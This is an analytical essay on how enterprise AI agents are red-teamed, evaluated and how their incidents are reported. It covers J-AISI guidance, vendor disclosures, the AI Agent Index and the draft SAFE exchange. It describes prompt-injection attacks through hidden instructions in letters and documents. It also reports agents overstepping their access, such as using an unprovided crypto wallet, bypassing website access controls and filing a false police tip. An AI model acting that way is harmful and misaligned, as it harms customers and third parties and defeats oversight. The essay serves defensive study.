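Even so, the medium rating looks lenient. When the team planned the trial, it scored this scenario high for both feasibility and impact. One successful attack was little more than a request to summarise documents with confidentiality labels, which takes no technical skill. On J-AISI's scale, attacks that need no special knowledge and direct leaks of confidential information each get 3 points. That would make the total 6 instead of the 4 in the final report, and the company would have to fix the fault in the current system.

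Some of the other risks were low because the company's staff review the chatbot's answers before anything reaches a customer, and no other software acts on those answers. The testers noted that a later change to the system could remove these protections.

The testers did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true, and they did not always confirm that an apparent success would work as a real attack. The final report suggests fixes but includes no retest, so it is unclear whether the trial made the chatbot any safer.

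### Compared with OpenAI's procedure

J-AISI and OpenAI take similar approaches to red-teaming. According to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI enhances AI safety with new red teaming methods*, OpenAI used to rely mostly on manual testing, as when outside experts tested its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, but now uses both human and AI testers. J-AISI also recommends combining automated tools, AI agents and human experts.

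OpenAI and J-AISI differ more in the consequences of a bad result. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and safety reviews can delay a release, while J-AISI's scores help a firm decide which faults to fix first but never stop it from selling the product. OpenAI also lets outside assessors work inside the company, whereas J-AISI treats outside testers mainly as a way to fill gaps in a firm's skills.

OpenAI's procedure would be a poor replacement for J-AISI's because it was designed for models and doesn't cover the database and plug-ins that a vendor adds. A vendor would do better to follow J-AISI's steps and add a rule, such as not launching a product while any fault scores 5 or 6.

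### How vendors carry it out

HubSpot, an American company that sells marketing and sales software, has disclosed a penetration test of its Breeze agents but not the method or detailed results. According to Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, HubSpot's model card lists prompt injection as an area that red-teaming covered, but "without full remediation". If that is right, HubSpot deserves some credit for admitting it. But customers still can't tell how often the attacks worked or what an agent could do after a successful attack.

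Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, also describes some limits on the damage, since Breeze agents cannot run arbitrary code and customers can require approval for individual tools. But the agents work in the background, and there is no way to stop an individual agent partway through a task. HubSpot promises customers AI they can "understand and verify". To do that, they would need at least the number of attacks, the number that succeeded and a list of what remains unfixed. Gaps in safety disclosure are common, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of 30 agents.

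NTT DATA, a large Japanese IT integrator, sells red-teaming to other organisations. NTT DATA's *AI Red Teaming* describes a service that covers both models on their own and the systems built around them. Clients can use it to choose between models, design instructions and safeguards, or check a product before launch. NTT DATA sets up a test environment on the client's premises or its own, runs the tests, and delivers a report that rates each risk and recommends fixes.

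NTT DATA's testing service should be especially useful for Japanese products, because the company builds test data for local languages and contexts, where a model trained mostly on English may do worse. Its example criteria are offensive language, discriminatory content and bias, which are all faults in what a model writes, so a client buying an agent should ask whether the tests also cover instructions planted in text the agent reads and the agent's use of tools. NTT DATA also helps clients redesign their systems after testing, so it may earn more if it finds more faults, which is probably better than having an incentive to find none. It has not published any clients' results, so outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are.

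Salesforce has published more about its methods and describes testing both a model and a finished product. More than 100 employees attacked a version of xGen, a chat model that Salesforce trained itself, in open-ended conversations. In 2024, two Salesforce teams tested the assistant that later became Agentforce. Salesforce says they focused on direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the product, and tried to get past the safeguards against offensive, irrelevant or incorrect output. They used software to reword known attacks while keeping their meaning. These tests concentrated on what the assistant wrote, but an agent that reads customers' emails also needs tests with malicious instructions planted in those emails.

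Microsoft comes closer to publishing results. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), its red team drew on tests of more than 100 products and described several cases in detail. In one, an outdated component in a video-processing product let attackers reach internal systems, a fault that ordinary penetration testing looks for. The team also concluded that attackers don't need to know a model's inner workings to break an AI system, which suggests that vendors can run realistic tests on a model they rent. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and a Copilot Studio customer cannot look up how many attacks on that product succeeded.

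### What sixty failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers hide an instruction in each of 60 letters and upload them to the bank's agent, which ignores every instruction. This result would not be enough for the bank's managers to conclude that the agent is safe. If the agent followed such instructions 5% of the time, it would still have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of passing 60 independent attempts without a failure. With a true failure rate of 1%, it would pass all 60 more than half the time.

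A tester who sees no failures in *n* attempts can find the highest failure rate *p* consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Sixty attempts without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5% on comparable attempts. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

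The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the agent will face later. Sixty rewordings of one trick are closer to one independent attempt than to 60. Repeating an attack word for word is still useful because a model can respond differently each time, which is why J-AISI recommends it. But repetition measures how reliably the agent resists that one attack and shows little about how it handles others.

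Real attackers deliberately violate the second assumption. They study each failure, change their approach and keep going until something works. If the agent always resists 19 kinds of hidden instruction and always obeys a twentieth, a tester who picks among the 20 at random would measure a failure rate of about 5%. An attacker who discovers the twentieth would use it every time, and nearly all of the next 10,000 attempts could succeed. For the same reason, the seven results from J-AISI's 100 procedures do not mean that the chatbot fails 7% of the time.

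Attackers can also make far more attempts than most testers. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Unimon's *Automating AI Red Teaming* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack AI agents in a contest run by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Few vendors could test on that scale. J-AISI warns that a real attacker may still succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails.

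The calculation works better for accidental harm. Salesforce separates malicious use from benign misuse, in which ordinary users get a harmful result without meaning to. Customers who ask about a lost card aren't adapting their questions to defeat the agent. If the bank finds no harmful answers to 3,000 past questions drawn at random, it has good evidence that such answers will be rare, as long as its customers and the agent stay much the same.

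### When the supplier's tests are enough

Many vendors could object that they don't need to test for catastrophic misuse because the lab that built their model has already done so. If a company that sells an invoice agent repeated those tests, it would have less time to test how the agent handles forged invoices, which the agent will certainly receive.

The objection is right for many products. It holds if the vendor uses the model version the supplier tested, leaves the supplier's safeguards in place, and adds no tools or data that would make a dangerous request easier to carry out. The vendor should also check the system card to confirm that the supplier tested for the relevant hazard.

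A lab's testing of the underlying model does not excuse a vendor from testing its own product. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms building applications may be unable or unwilling to red-team and may trust that the model underneath is safe. Most of the people who can run expert tests at scale work for the AI labs. The paper proposes public red-teaming exercises, partly because these could help smaller firms. In one exercise, held at a security conference in 2024, skilled volunteers attacked office software from four companies. Such events could give a small vendor its first serious test, but the vendor would still need to retest after each major change to its product.

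Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's contracts. This changes the model's weights and can weaken its refusals, even if the examples are harmless. The supplier tested the model before these changes, so the test results may no longer hold. J-AISI calls for customised red-teaming of fine-tuned models because the extra training data is a new component.

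New tools can have a similar effect without changing the model. A vendor that gives a model control of a telecoms network or laboratory equipment may create a danger that the supplier never tested for. J-AISI's staff chatbot posed little risk partly because no other software acted on its answers, and connecting it to even one program that did could change that.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it, so tests of the original safeguards reveal little about what a determined user could do. A vendor that keeps an open model on its own servers can add safeguards and test them thoroughly, because it has full access to the weights. But J-AISI warns that some open models lack proper protections even in their latest version, and that a product built on an older version may be vulnerable to newer attacks. A vendor that releases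 its own capable open model needs to test it for dangerous capabilities first, because it cannot recall the copies afterwards.

Most vendors that alter a rented model can start by sending it the same set of clearly dangerous requests before and after the change and counting the refusals. This is much cheaper than a lab's tests. If the number of refusals falls, they should undo the change or bring in experts. If it stays the same, the safeguards have probably survived, although this check cannot reveal dangers from new tools.

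## Evaluations in enterprise products

Counting a model's refusals before and after a change is a simple evaluation. Frontier labs run much larger ones and publish many of the results in system cards. A vendor that rents a model can show those results to its customers, who may assume they apply to the vendor's product. But the lab tested the model without the vendor's instructions, data, tools or permissions, and each of these can change what the product does.

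### Why a model's results don't carry over to the product

Suppose a bank builds an agent on Claude, which answered nearly every question about lost cards correctly when Anthropic tested it. The bank tells the agent to keep replies under 50 words, and it starts leaving out the advice to check recent payments. It also fetches a list of fees that is a year old and quotes a wrong figure, although the model read the list correctly. If the agent has a tool for blocking cards, misreading a card number can leave a customer unable to pay for her shopping, whereas in a test of the model alone the same mistake would produce one wrong sentence. The agent's permissions determine how many customers this could happen to.

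In October 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute set up a task force of AI companies to try out its free testing tool. In the institute's report, *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (2026), members warned that tests of a model alone miss accidents that start in retrieved documents, tools, permissions, or the settings for logs and filters. They also warned that testing the whole system can greatly increase the workload, and wanted guidance on a reasonable scope. In February 2026 an international network of government testing institutes agreed on several principles for evaluating models but left open how evaluation should extend to systems, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

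Vendors could reasonably limit their testing to what they add, running complete tasks with the tools connected and testing actions that are hard to undo first. They also need to repeat some of those tests whenever a supplier updates a component. The task force pointed out that vendors don't control these updates and that those with complicated supply chains may not notice all of them.

Even a good test of a product may not apply to a particular customer. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, including Agentforce, generally offer some guardrails (filters and limits on what an agent may do) as optional modules. If a vendor tests with a guardrail on and a customer leaves it off, the result is weak evidence about that customer's agent. Nine of the 13 enterprise agents in their index also let customers choose the model. Vendors can't test every combination, but they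 can tell customers which ones they tested and give them the tests to run on their own configurations.

### Small failure rates over many steps

A chatbot answers in one step, but an agent may need 20 to handle a disputed payment, such as reading the complaint, finding the account, and comparing transactions. If each step has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 99% accuracy per step for an agent that makes a mistake in about 18% of tasks.

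The steps of a real task are rarely independent. If each of 20 steps fails 1% of the time on average, the chance of at least one failure can be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how much the failures overlap. It is 1% if all the steps fail on the same tasks, and 20% if no task contains more than one failure, because the 20 chances then add up.

Failures probably cluster in most products, because some tasks are harder than others. If one complaint in ten arrives as a badly scanned letter, each step in handling such a letter fails 10% of the time, and the agent never fails on anything else, the average failure rate per step is still 1%. The chance of at least one failure in a 20-step task drops to 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 9%, half the figure for independent steps. But the average would not show that customers who send badly scanned letters meet a failure 88% of the time.

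A mistake can also affect later steps. If the agent opens the wrong account in step 3, it does everything afterwards to the wrong person's account. This makes each failure more damaging, but it does not change the 18% if the 1% is a step's chance of failing when every earlier step went right.

If a check after each step catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the failure rate per step falls to 0.1% and the chance of a failure over 20 independent steps falls to about 2%. A person can do some of this checking, but enterprise agents often run without human oversight. Staufer and colleagues list six platforms, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and IBM's watsonx, whose agents can start work when an email arrives and finish it with no human involved.

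A vendor should measure failures per task as well as per step. To keep failures below 1% of 20-step tasks, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts, assuming the steps are independent. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without failures, a tester would need about 6,000 steps without a failure to support that step failure rate. Three hundred complete tasks contain that many steps. If all 300 succeed, they support the 1% limit directly, without any assumption about how the steps depend on each other, as long as the tasks resemble those that customers bring.

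### The AI Agent Index

Outsiders can't easily tell how many vendors run tests like these. The best available count is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 agents that work with little supervision, are publicly available, handle general tasks without programming, and either attract wide interest or come from a large or prominent developer. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety, using information public by 31 December 2025, and did not test the agents. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four sent substantive comments.

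| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Across all three types, 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards that covered the agent itself, and all four come from frontier labs. That count may be too high, because the entry for Claude Code relies on a section about agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Opus 4.5, and elsewhere Staufer and colleagues count only two dedicated agent cards.

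Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so most of the published safety evidence is about these shared models, and very little is about what each vendor built around them. Staufer and colleagues warn that relying on documents about the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

The gap between enterprise and chat agents is only partly a gap between vendors and labs. The enterprise group includes products from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, while the chat group includes Manus, which had public information in only one of the eight safety fields. OpenAI has published a system card for ChatGPT Agent, but Staufer and colleagues found little about the built-in protections in AgentKit, its kit for building agents. This suggests that the type of product matters as well as the company. It is much easier for a developer to describe how its own finished agent behaves than how agents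 its customers have yet to build will behave.

The AI Agent Index also measures only disclosure. Its entry for Agentforce has "None found" for the risks evaluated, internal safety results and third-party testing. Yet in a 2025 report that the OECD published before the index's cutoff date, Salesforce described penetration tests of Agentforce and adversarial tests for bias and toxicity in its AI products. That passage gives no results, so "None found" seems right for internal safety results but doubtful for the risks evaluated. The index could also be missing documents in languages other than English and Mandarin, which matters for any comparison with Japanese vendors.

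The AI Agent Index has had no new edition so far, so its *Further Details* page still describes the situation on 31 December 2025, and vendors have had most of 2026 to publish more. The one comparison over time for Agentforce is not encouraging. The previous edition's entry, AI Agent Index's *Agentforce Agents*, also recorded no safety evaluations by Salesforce, and the company's newer answers in the OECD pilot repeat the 2025 description of its testing almost word for word.

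### Certificates in place of test results

A customer who asks a vendor about safety is more likely to receive a certificate than a test result. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents. Three documents are common, and a bank could receive all three without learning how its agent behaves.

| Document | What an auditor examines | What the bank would still need to test |
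|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls for security and, in some reports, privacy or availability | Whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a letter |
| ISO 27001 certificate | How the vendor manages information security | Whether the agent quotes the right fees |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages its AI work, including responsibilities and risk assessments | How often the agent fails to finish a task correctly |

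These documents are useful because the bank needs to know that the vendor restricts access to its servers, and a vendor with an orderly process for managing AI is probably more likely to test its products. But a well-run company can still sell a poor agent. *2025年度 適合性評価SWG 活動報告書の公開*, from the Japan AI Safety Institute's working group on certification, also lists organisations, AI systems, AI services and the interaction between people and AI as separate things to assess.

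Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) offers customers a document about its latest vulnerability test of Agentforce. The document covers which tests took place and their scope. For an outside assessment of how Salesforce tracks and fixes vulnerabilities, it refers customers to the SOC 2 report. From the two documents, customers can learn that Salesforce ran a test and has a process for dealing with faults, but not what the test found. HubSpot's customers are in much the same position with its penetration test.

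### J-AISI's evaluation guide

J-AISI's guide to evaluation accompanies its guide to red-teaming, and both are voluntary. The first version, from September 2024, listed ten things to evaluate in a product built on a language model. Seven are risks the red-teaming guide also covers, such as harmful output and leaks of private data. The other three are explainability, data quality and verifiability (whether anyone can check how the system was built and how it works).

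Most of the original list concerned what a system writes. J-AISI expanded it in version 1.20 on 7 July 2026, after drawing more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications on agents. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026), the new version adds an agent's autonomous behaviour and its interaction with the outside world. Evaluators should check, for example, whether they can observe and control an agent that deletes files or gives itself more permissions, whether it sends out information it should keep private, and whether it can reach only the data and tools it needs.

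J-AISI added nothing about agents under verifiability because its survey found no related risks. This is surprising, since if the bank's agent changes an address and the customer denies requesting it, the bank has to be able to reconstruct what the agent read and did.

J-AISI's guide expects the company that trains a model to evaluate it during training, and the company that builds it into a product to evaluate the product. Both should repeat their evaluations over time. The guide leaves most of this work to the managers responsible for developing or providing the system, and describes evaluation by independent colleagues or outside firms as useful. A vendor could still say it had followed the guide if it tested its own product and showed nobody the results.

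### The free testing tool

Many companies lacked the expertise to turn the guide into tests, so in September 2025 J-AISI released a tool that does some of this for them. Anyone can download and use it for free and modify the code.

The tool evaluates systems that take in and produce text. It comes with 258 questions, each paired with a description of a good answer. For a request for help with a crime, for example, a good answer might be a refusal. The tool sends the questions to the product, and a second AI model checks whether each answer fits its description. Someone at the company then completes a checklist of 92 questions on matters the automatic test cannot cover, such as how the company runs the system and who is accountable for it. The tool combines the results of both parts into a score for each of the guide's ten original topics. Companies can also replace the standard questions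 with their own, so the bank could use 200 questions about its fees.

The scores mix the product's measured behaviour with the company's description of itself, so a vendor could raise some of them by giving more favourable answers to the checklist. The automatic part is also small, with only 258 questions. If J-AISI had spread them evenly over the ten topics, each would have about 26, and a product that passed all 26 could still fail up to about 11% of similar questions.

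J-AISI sets no pass mark, because the necessary level of safety depends on what a product does. It intends the tool mainly for comparing the same system before and after a change, and the tool seems well suited to that. A vendor that switches from one version of Claude to the next could run all 258 questions on both and look into any topic where the score fell.

### What the task force found lacking

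The task force met monthly from October 2025 to March 2026. Its members include NEC, Fujitsu, NTT DATA, Preferred Networks, SB Intuitions, Nomura Research Institute and Microsoft. They tried the tool and told J-AISI what was missing, but their report contains no scores for any member's product. The report is good evidence that important vendors in Japan know the tool and have used it at least once. It is unknown whether any of them uses the tool to decide if a product is ready for sale.

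Members' most basic complaint was that nobody can say how much testing is enough. They wanted a standard they could cite to their managers and customers, and all four outside experts whom J-AISI interviewed agreed that companies don't know how much they have to test. One proposal was to list a few failures that no product may show and weight the rest according to the product's use. This looks like the most valuable idea in the report, since a short list of forbidden failures could stop a release in a way that an average score cannot.

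Members also listed several technical gaps:

- The tool sees only what goes into a system and what comes out, so it cannot show whether a fault began in the model, the retrieved documents or a connected program.
- Single questions miss attacks that build up over a long conversation.
- The AI model that judges the answers has biases of its own, and both it and the product can respond differently each time. Members suggested repeating questions and using several judges.
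- The standard questions do not cover the laws of particular fields such as medicine or finance, and members wanted more on Japanese ideas of public decency and on what is suitable for different ages.
- The tool does not cover images, sound or robots, and members expected systems of several cooperating agents to raise new problems.

Other difficulties had more to do with money. Members said that safety work is hard to defend in a budget because its benefit is that nothing goes wrong. They also said that when a cloud provider, a model developer and an integrator all contribute to a product, each can put off paying for tests. Members found it expensive to keep the evidence that makes a result useful later, such as the model version, settings, logs and reasons for each judgement.

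The experts thought companies would value the tool more if its results could help prove that they had taken reasonable care, as the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) also notes. But the 258 questions are public, so a vendor could adjust its product to answer those particular questions well. A court or customer should give such a score little weight unless somebody has also tested the product with questions the vendor had not seen.

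The task force's list is not a development plan, and J-AISI intends to work out its priorities with the members. Some related work has moved ahead, including the new agent topics in the guide, which came three months after the report. *AISIの活動紹介*, by J-AISI's director 村上 (2026), also presents JAI-Trust, a project to build a Japanese benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI.

### Results that only customers see

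Vendors can reply that their test results don't appear in public documents because enterprise customers receive them privately, under confidentiality agreements. This is plausible, since a public list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, and a large bank can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the results. The AI Agent Index would miss these reports.

The reply is also easy to make and hard for an outsider to disprove, so it needs checking. Researchers could promise anonymity to a random sample of a vendor's customers and ask what they received before they signed. The answers would support the vendor only if the documents covered the finished product, gave the number of tests and failures, and listed what remained unfixed, so a SOC 2 report would not count. The sample should include small firms, which have much less bargaining power than a bank and may have received only a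 brochure.

The Japan AI Safety Institute could do this by adding a question about test results to its existing surveys, which have asked since 2024 how well AI providers explain their systems to users. Vendors could also let an independent auditor read the private reports and publish the product version, the date, the number of tests and the share of customers who received the results, without describing any weakness.

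A customer can do a smaller check on its own. The bank could pick 30 tests at random from the vendor's report and run them on its own agent, with its own instructions, data and permissions. If many more fail than the report suggests, either the report is unreliable or the bank's setup has changed the agent's behaviour. The bank needs to find out which before it lets customers use the agent.

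## Incident reporting among vendors

A vendor also learns about an agent's faults from what goes wrong once customers start using it. To share those lessons, the vendor has to admit to failures that outsiders might never have noticed.

### Four kinds of event

The bank's customer-service agent could give rise to four kinds of event, each of which needs a different response.

| Kind of event | Example | What the vendor can do |
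|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | The card-blocking tool accepts requests from anyone on the internet | Patch the tool |
| AI incident | The agent obeys text hidden in a letter and changes another customer's address | Undo the change and narrow the agent's permissions |
| Near miss | The agent requests the same change, but a permission check stops it | Find out whether other customers have that check switched on |
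| Misuse report | A fraudster gets the agent to write convincing scam messages | Block the account and warn the bank |

Software firms have long handled vulnerabilities by patching them and listing them in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. This routine fits the behaviour of AI models badly. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE numbers excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), which the company asks people to report through separate channels. NIST, the US standards agency, plans a similar division in *AI Incident Management*, with one line of work on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on AI misuse and malfunction.

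In Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs gives a reason for the division. He says that when a model finds and uses access it should not have, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability to assign a number to. That is mostly true of the model, but a vendor can usually remove a tool or narrow a permission. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news. The near miss in the table could be a real incident at a bank that had switched off the permission check.

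Firms may also fail to recognise an AI incident. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) notes that many AI incidents first look like ordinary security incidents and are traced to the AI only after further analysis. If the bank's staff record the changed address as a typing error, the vendor will never hear about it.

### Four audiences

If hidden text manipulates a vendor's AI agent at a bank, the bank needs to know quickly which accounts the agent accessed or changed. Other vendors need to know how the hidden text worked, but not which bank received it. Governments want to know how serious the incident was and whether similar ones are happening elsewhere. The public needs enough information to judge whether to trust the product.

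A firm can report well to one of these audiences and not at all to another. Suppose the vendor phones the bank within an hour, restores the address and explains the cause, but doesn't tell the 200 other customers who use the same tool. The bank would have little to complain about, but the same letter could work on any of the other customers.

Reporting among the frontier labs is uneven in this way too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the arrangement with concrete safety improvements at member firms. But a bank that uses these firms' models gets no access to what they share. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose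 models, developers report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

### What the labs publish, and whether vendors do the same

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In one, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. In another, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI had said earlier that the industry had no standard for when to share such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). In September, it issued the first six reports under its own framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses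 six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

Many of these reports came late. The wallet payment took place on 26 June, but OpenAI did not discover it until September. All four cases the company added in mid-October dated from June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September.

Anthropic was also slow to disclose an incident. On 18 July, during a test, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted it through a Philadelphia police form. Anthropic disclosed this 83 days later, on 9 October, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). By then Anthropic had notified every government agency involved in its cases and briefed the White House. It left the agencies' names out of its public report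 because some affected parties had asked it to, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

It is unclear whether any enterprise vendor publishes a comparable list of its agents' failures. Vendors do disclose software vulnerabilities, and Microsoft has fixed a number of them in Azure and its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. But a list of patches would not include a case where an agent obeyed a hidden instruction while all the software around it worked as designed. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) states that organisations often investigate AI security incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves. If so, a vendor that published such a list would be unusual.

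Vendors may also stay silent because their incidents usually happen inside a customer's business, and the customer may not want anyone to know. This applies less to the labs, since most of the OpenAI cases that Forlini describes arose in the company's own testing. A vendor could still publish the cause, the date and the fix without naming the customer.

### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft proposal on 4 August 2026 for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would give vendors and labs a common place to report incidents. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped draft it. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The Linux Foundation is collecting comments on the draft.

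Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes what members would report. They would have to disclose an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- gained access to another organisation's system, or exploited it, without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation

Members would also report certain near misses. The reporting requirement would apply regardless of intent, so a firm would have to report a break-in even if everyone involved had believed the target was a simulation.

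SAFE is mainly a security scheme. It would require a vendor to report that a bank's agent had shown one customer another's balance, but probably not that the agent had quoted an outdated mortgage fee to thousands of people or that a recruitment chatbot had ranked applicants unfairly. A vendor could therefore comply fully without reporting the wrong answers its customers may see most often.

Members would also preserve evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software around the model, which has access to everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is a good one, but the logs are useful only if vendors keep them long enough. The labs have discovered incidents after two months, and a vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days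 would have little to hand over by then.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send a first, confidential report to the exchange |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the fixes |

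The schedule covers three of the four audiences and leaves out governments, which could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Members would still have to meet any legal duty to report to governments. The public report is the weakest step. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a firm that wanted to delay could probably find one that applied. Deadlines that run from the day of discovery would also not have shortened the months OpenAI took to notice its June incidents.

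SAFE was still a draft in early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. No launch or filed report has come to light since then. SAFE had no way to accept reports when the alliance proposed it, so probably none have been filed.

Another obstacle is that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, although Amazon has joined. Incident reviews are meant to cover the model, its safeguards, the tools, the monitoring and the people operating the system. If Amazon reported an incident in an agent that runs on Claude, the exchange could not complete such a review without Anthropic's cooperation.

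### J-AISI's incident response system

J-AISI published its AI Incident Response System in January 2026. Despite its name, it is a conceptual framework for detecting and containing incidents. It does not accept incident reports or set deadlines. It builds on the standard American guidance for responding to cyberattacks and adds two measures of how well prepared an organisation is. Observability is how far staff can see what the AI system is doing and why, and controllability is how precisely they can stop the part that has gone wrong.

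An organisation needs to be able both to identify a problem with its AI agent and to intervene. If a bank could see that its agent was reading a poisoned document but could not block that document, the damage would continue. If it could switch off the agent but not identify the problem, it would have to shut down the whole service, including the parts that worked.

J-AISI divides the supply chain into developers, providers and users, which correspond roughly to labs, vendors and deployers. It gives the invented example of a manufacturer whose planning agent reads an outside report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night. The developer says its model is normal, and the provider says the command was unexpected. Neither supplies the information needed to identify the cause, so the manufacturer never finds it and goes back to planning by hand.

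The developer and the provider could have prevented this problem by keeping records. J-AISI expects both to record the system's components, including its models, training data, outside services and the connections between them, and to update the record whenever something changes. The user's executives are responsible for organising and funding the incident response, and its security staff carry it out. In the bank's case, Anthropic would document Claude, Salesforce would document Agentforce, and the bank would need enough of both records to trace a wrong address to its source.

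This division is sensible because each firm documents the part it controls, but it deals more with keeping records than with reporting incidents. A provider could keep perfect records, help the manufacturer find the hidden instruction, and never warn its other customers. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) proposes common data formats, a shared response procedure and an early-warning network, but in May *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) still presented these as future needs. Nimura, J-AISI's chief researcher, also noted that the document does not specifically describe how to judge whether an organisation, as opposed to its AI system, is ready for an incident.

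J-AISI eventually wants an AI system to infer the cause of an incident and choose what to shut down. The three scenarios in which it shows this working well are invented. A bank would have to test such a system as carefully as the agent it supervises, since a wrong diagnosis could stop a healthy service or let an attack continue.

The records also affect who is held liable. J-AISI cites a United Nations model law on automated contracts that attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. J-AISI worries that users may bear more than their share of the blame. A bank therefore has good reason to demand a contractual right to its vendor's records, and a vendor may have reason to keep them vague.

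### Why a firm might stay silent

Suppose 20 vendors sell similar agents, and each has had one incident that the others could learn from. A firm that reports its incident loses 10 units of value through staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. Each report is worth 1 unit to every firm, including the one that files it, which gets expert analysis in return. If all 20 report, each gains 20 − 10 = 10 units, but a firm that withholds its report while the other 19 file theirs gains 19.

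A firm gains more by staying silent, whatever the others do. If *k* other firms report, it gains *k* + 1 − 10 by reporting and *k* by staying silent, which is 9 more. If every firm reasons this way, nobody reports and everyone gains 0, even though each report would have produced benefits of 20 at a cost of 10.

Confidentiality, reciprocity and a legal duty change a firm's incentives to report in different ways. In the table, confidentiality cuts a reporting firm's loss from 10 to 2, reciprocity allows only firms that report to read the other reports, and the legal duty adds an expected penalty of 12 for not reporting.

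| Arrangement | Report, if the other 19 do | Stay silent, if the other 19 report | Report alone | Stay silent, if nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10 | 19 | −9 | 0 |
| Confidentiality | 18 | 19 | −1 | 0 |
| Reciprocity | 10 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Confidentiality and reciprocity | 18 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Legal duty | 10 | 7 | −9 | −12 |

Confidentiality greatly reduces what a firm loses by reporting, but the firm still loses 2 and gains only 1, so it needs some further reward. Aviation offers one through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which SAFE's drafters took as their model. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, explains how it works. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the regulator. NASA protects their identity, and a pilot who reports promptly gets limited immunity for an unintended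 violation. If similar immunity were worth 3 to a vendor, a confidential report would bring it a net gain of 2.

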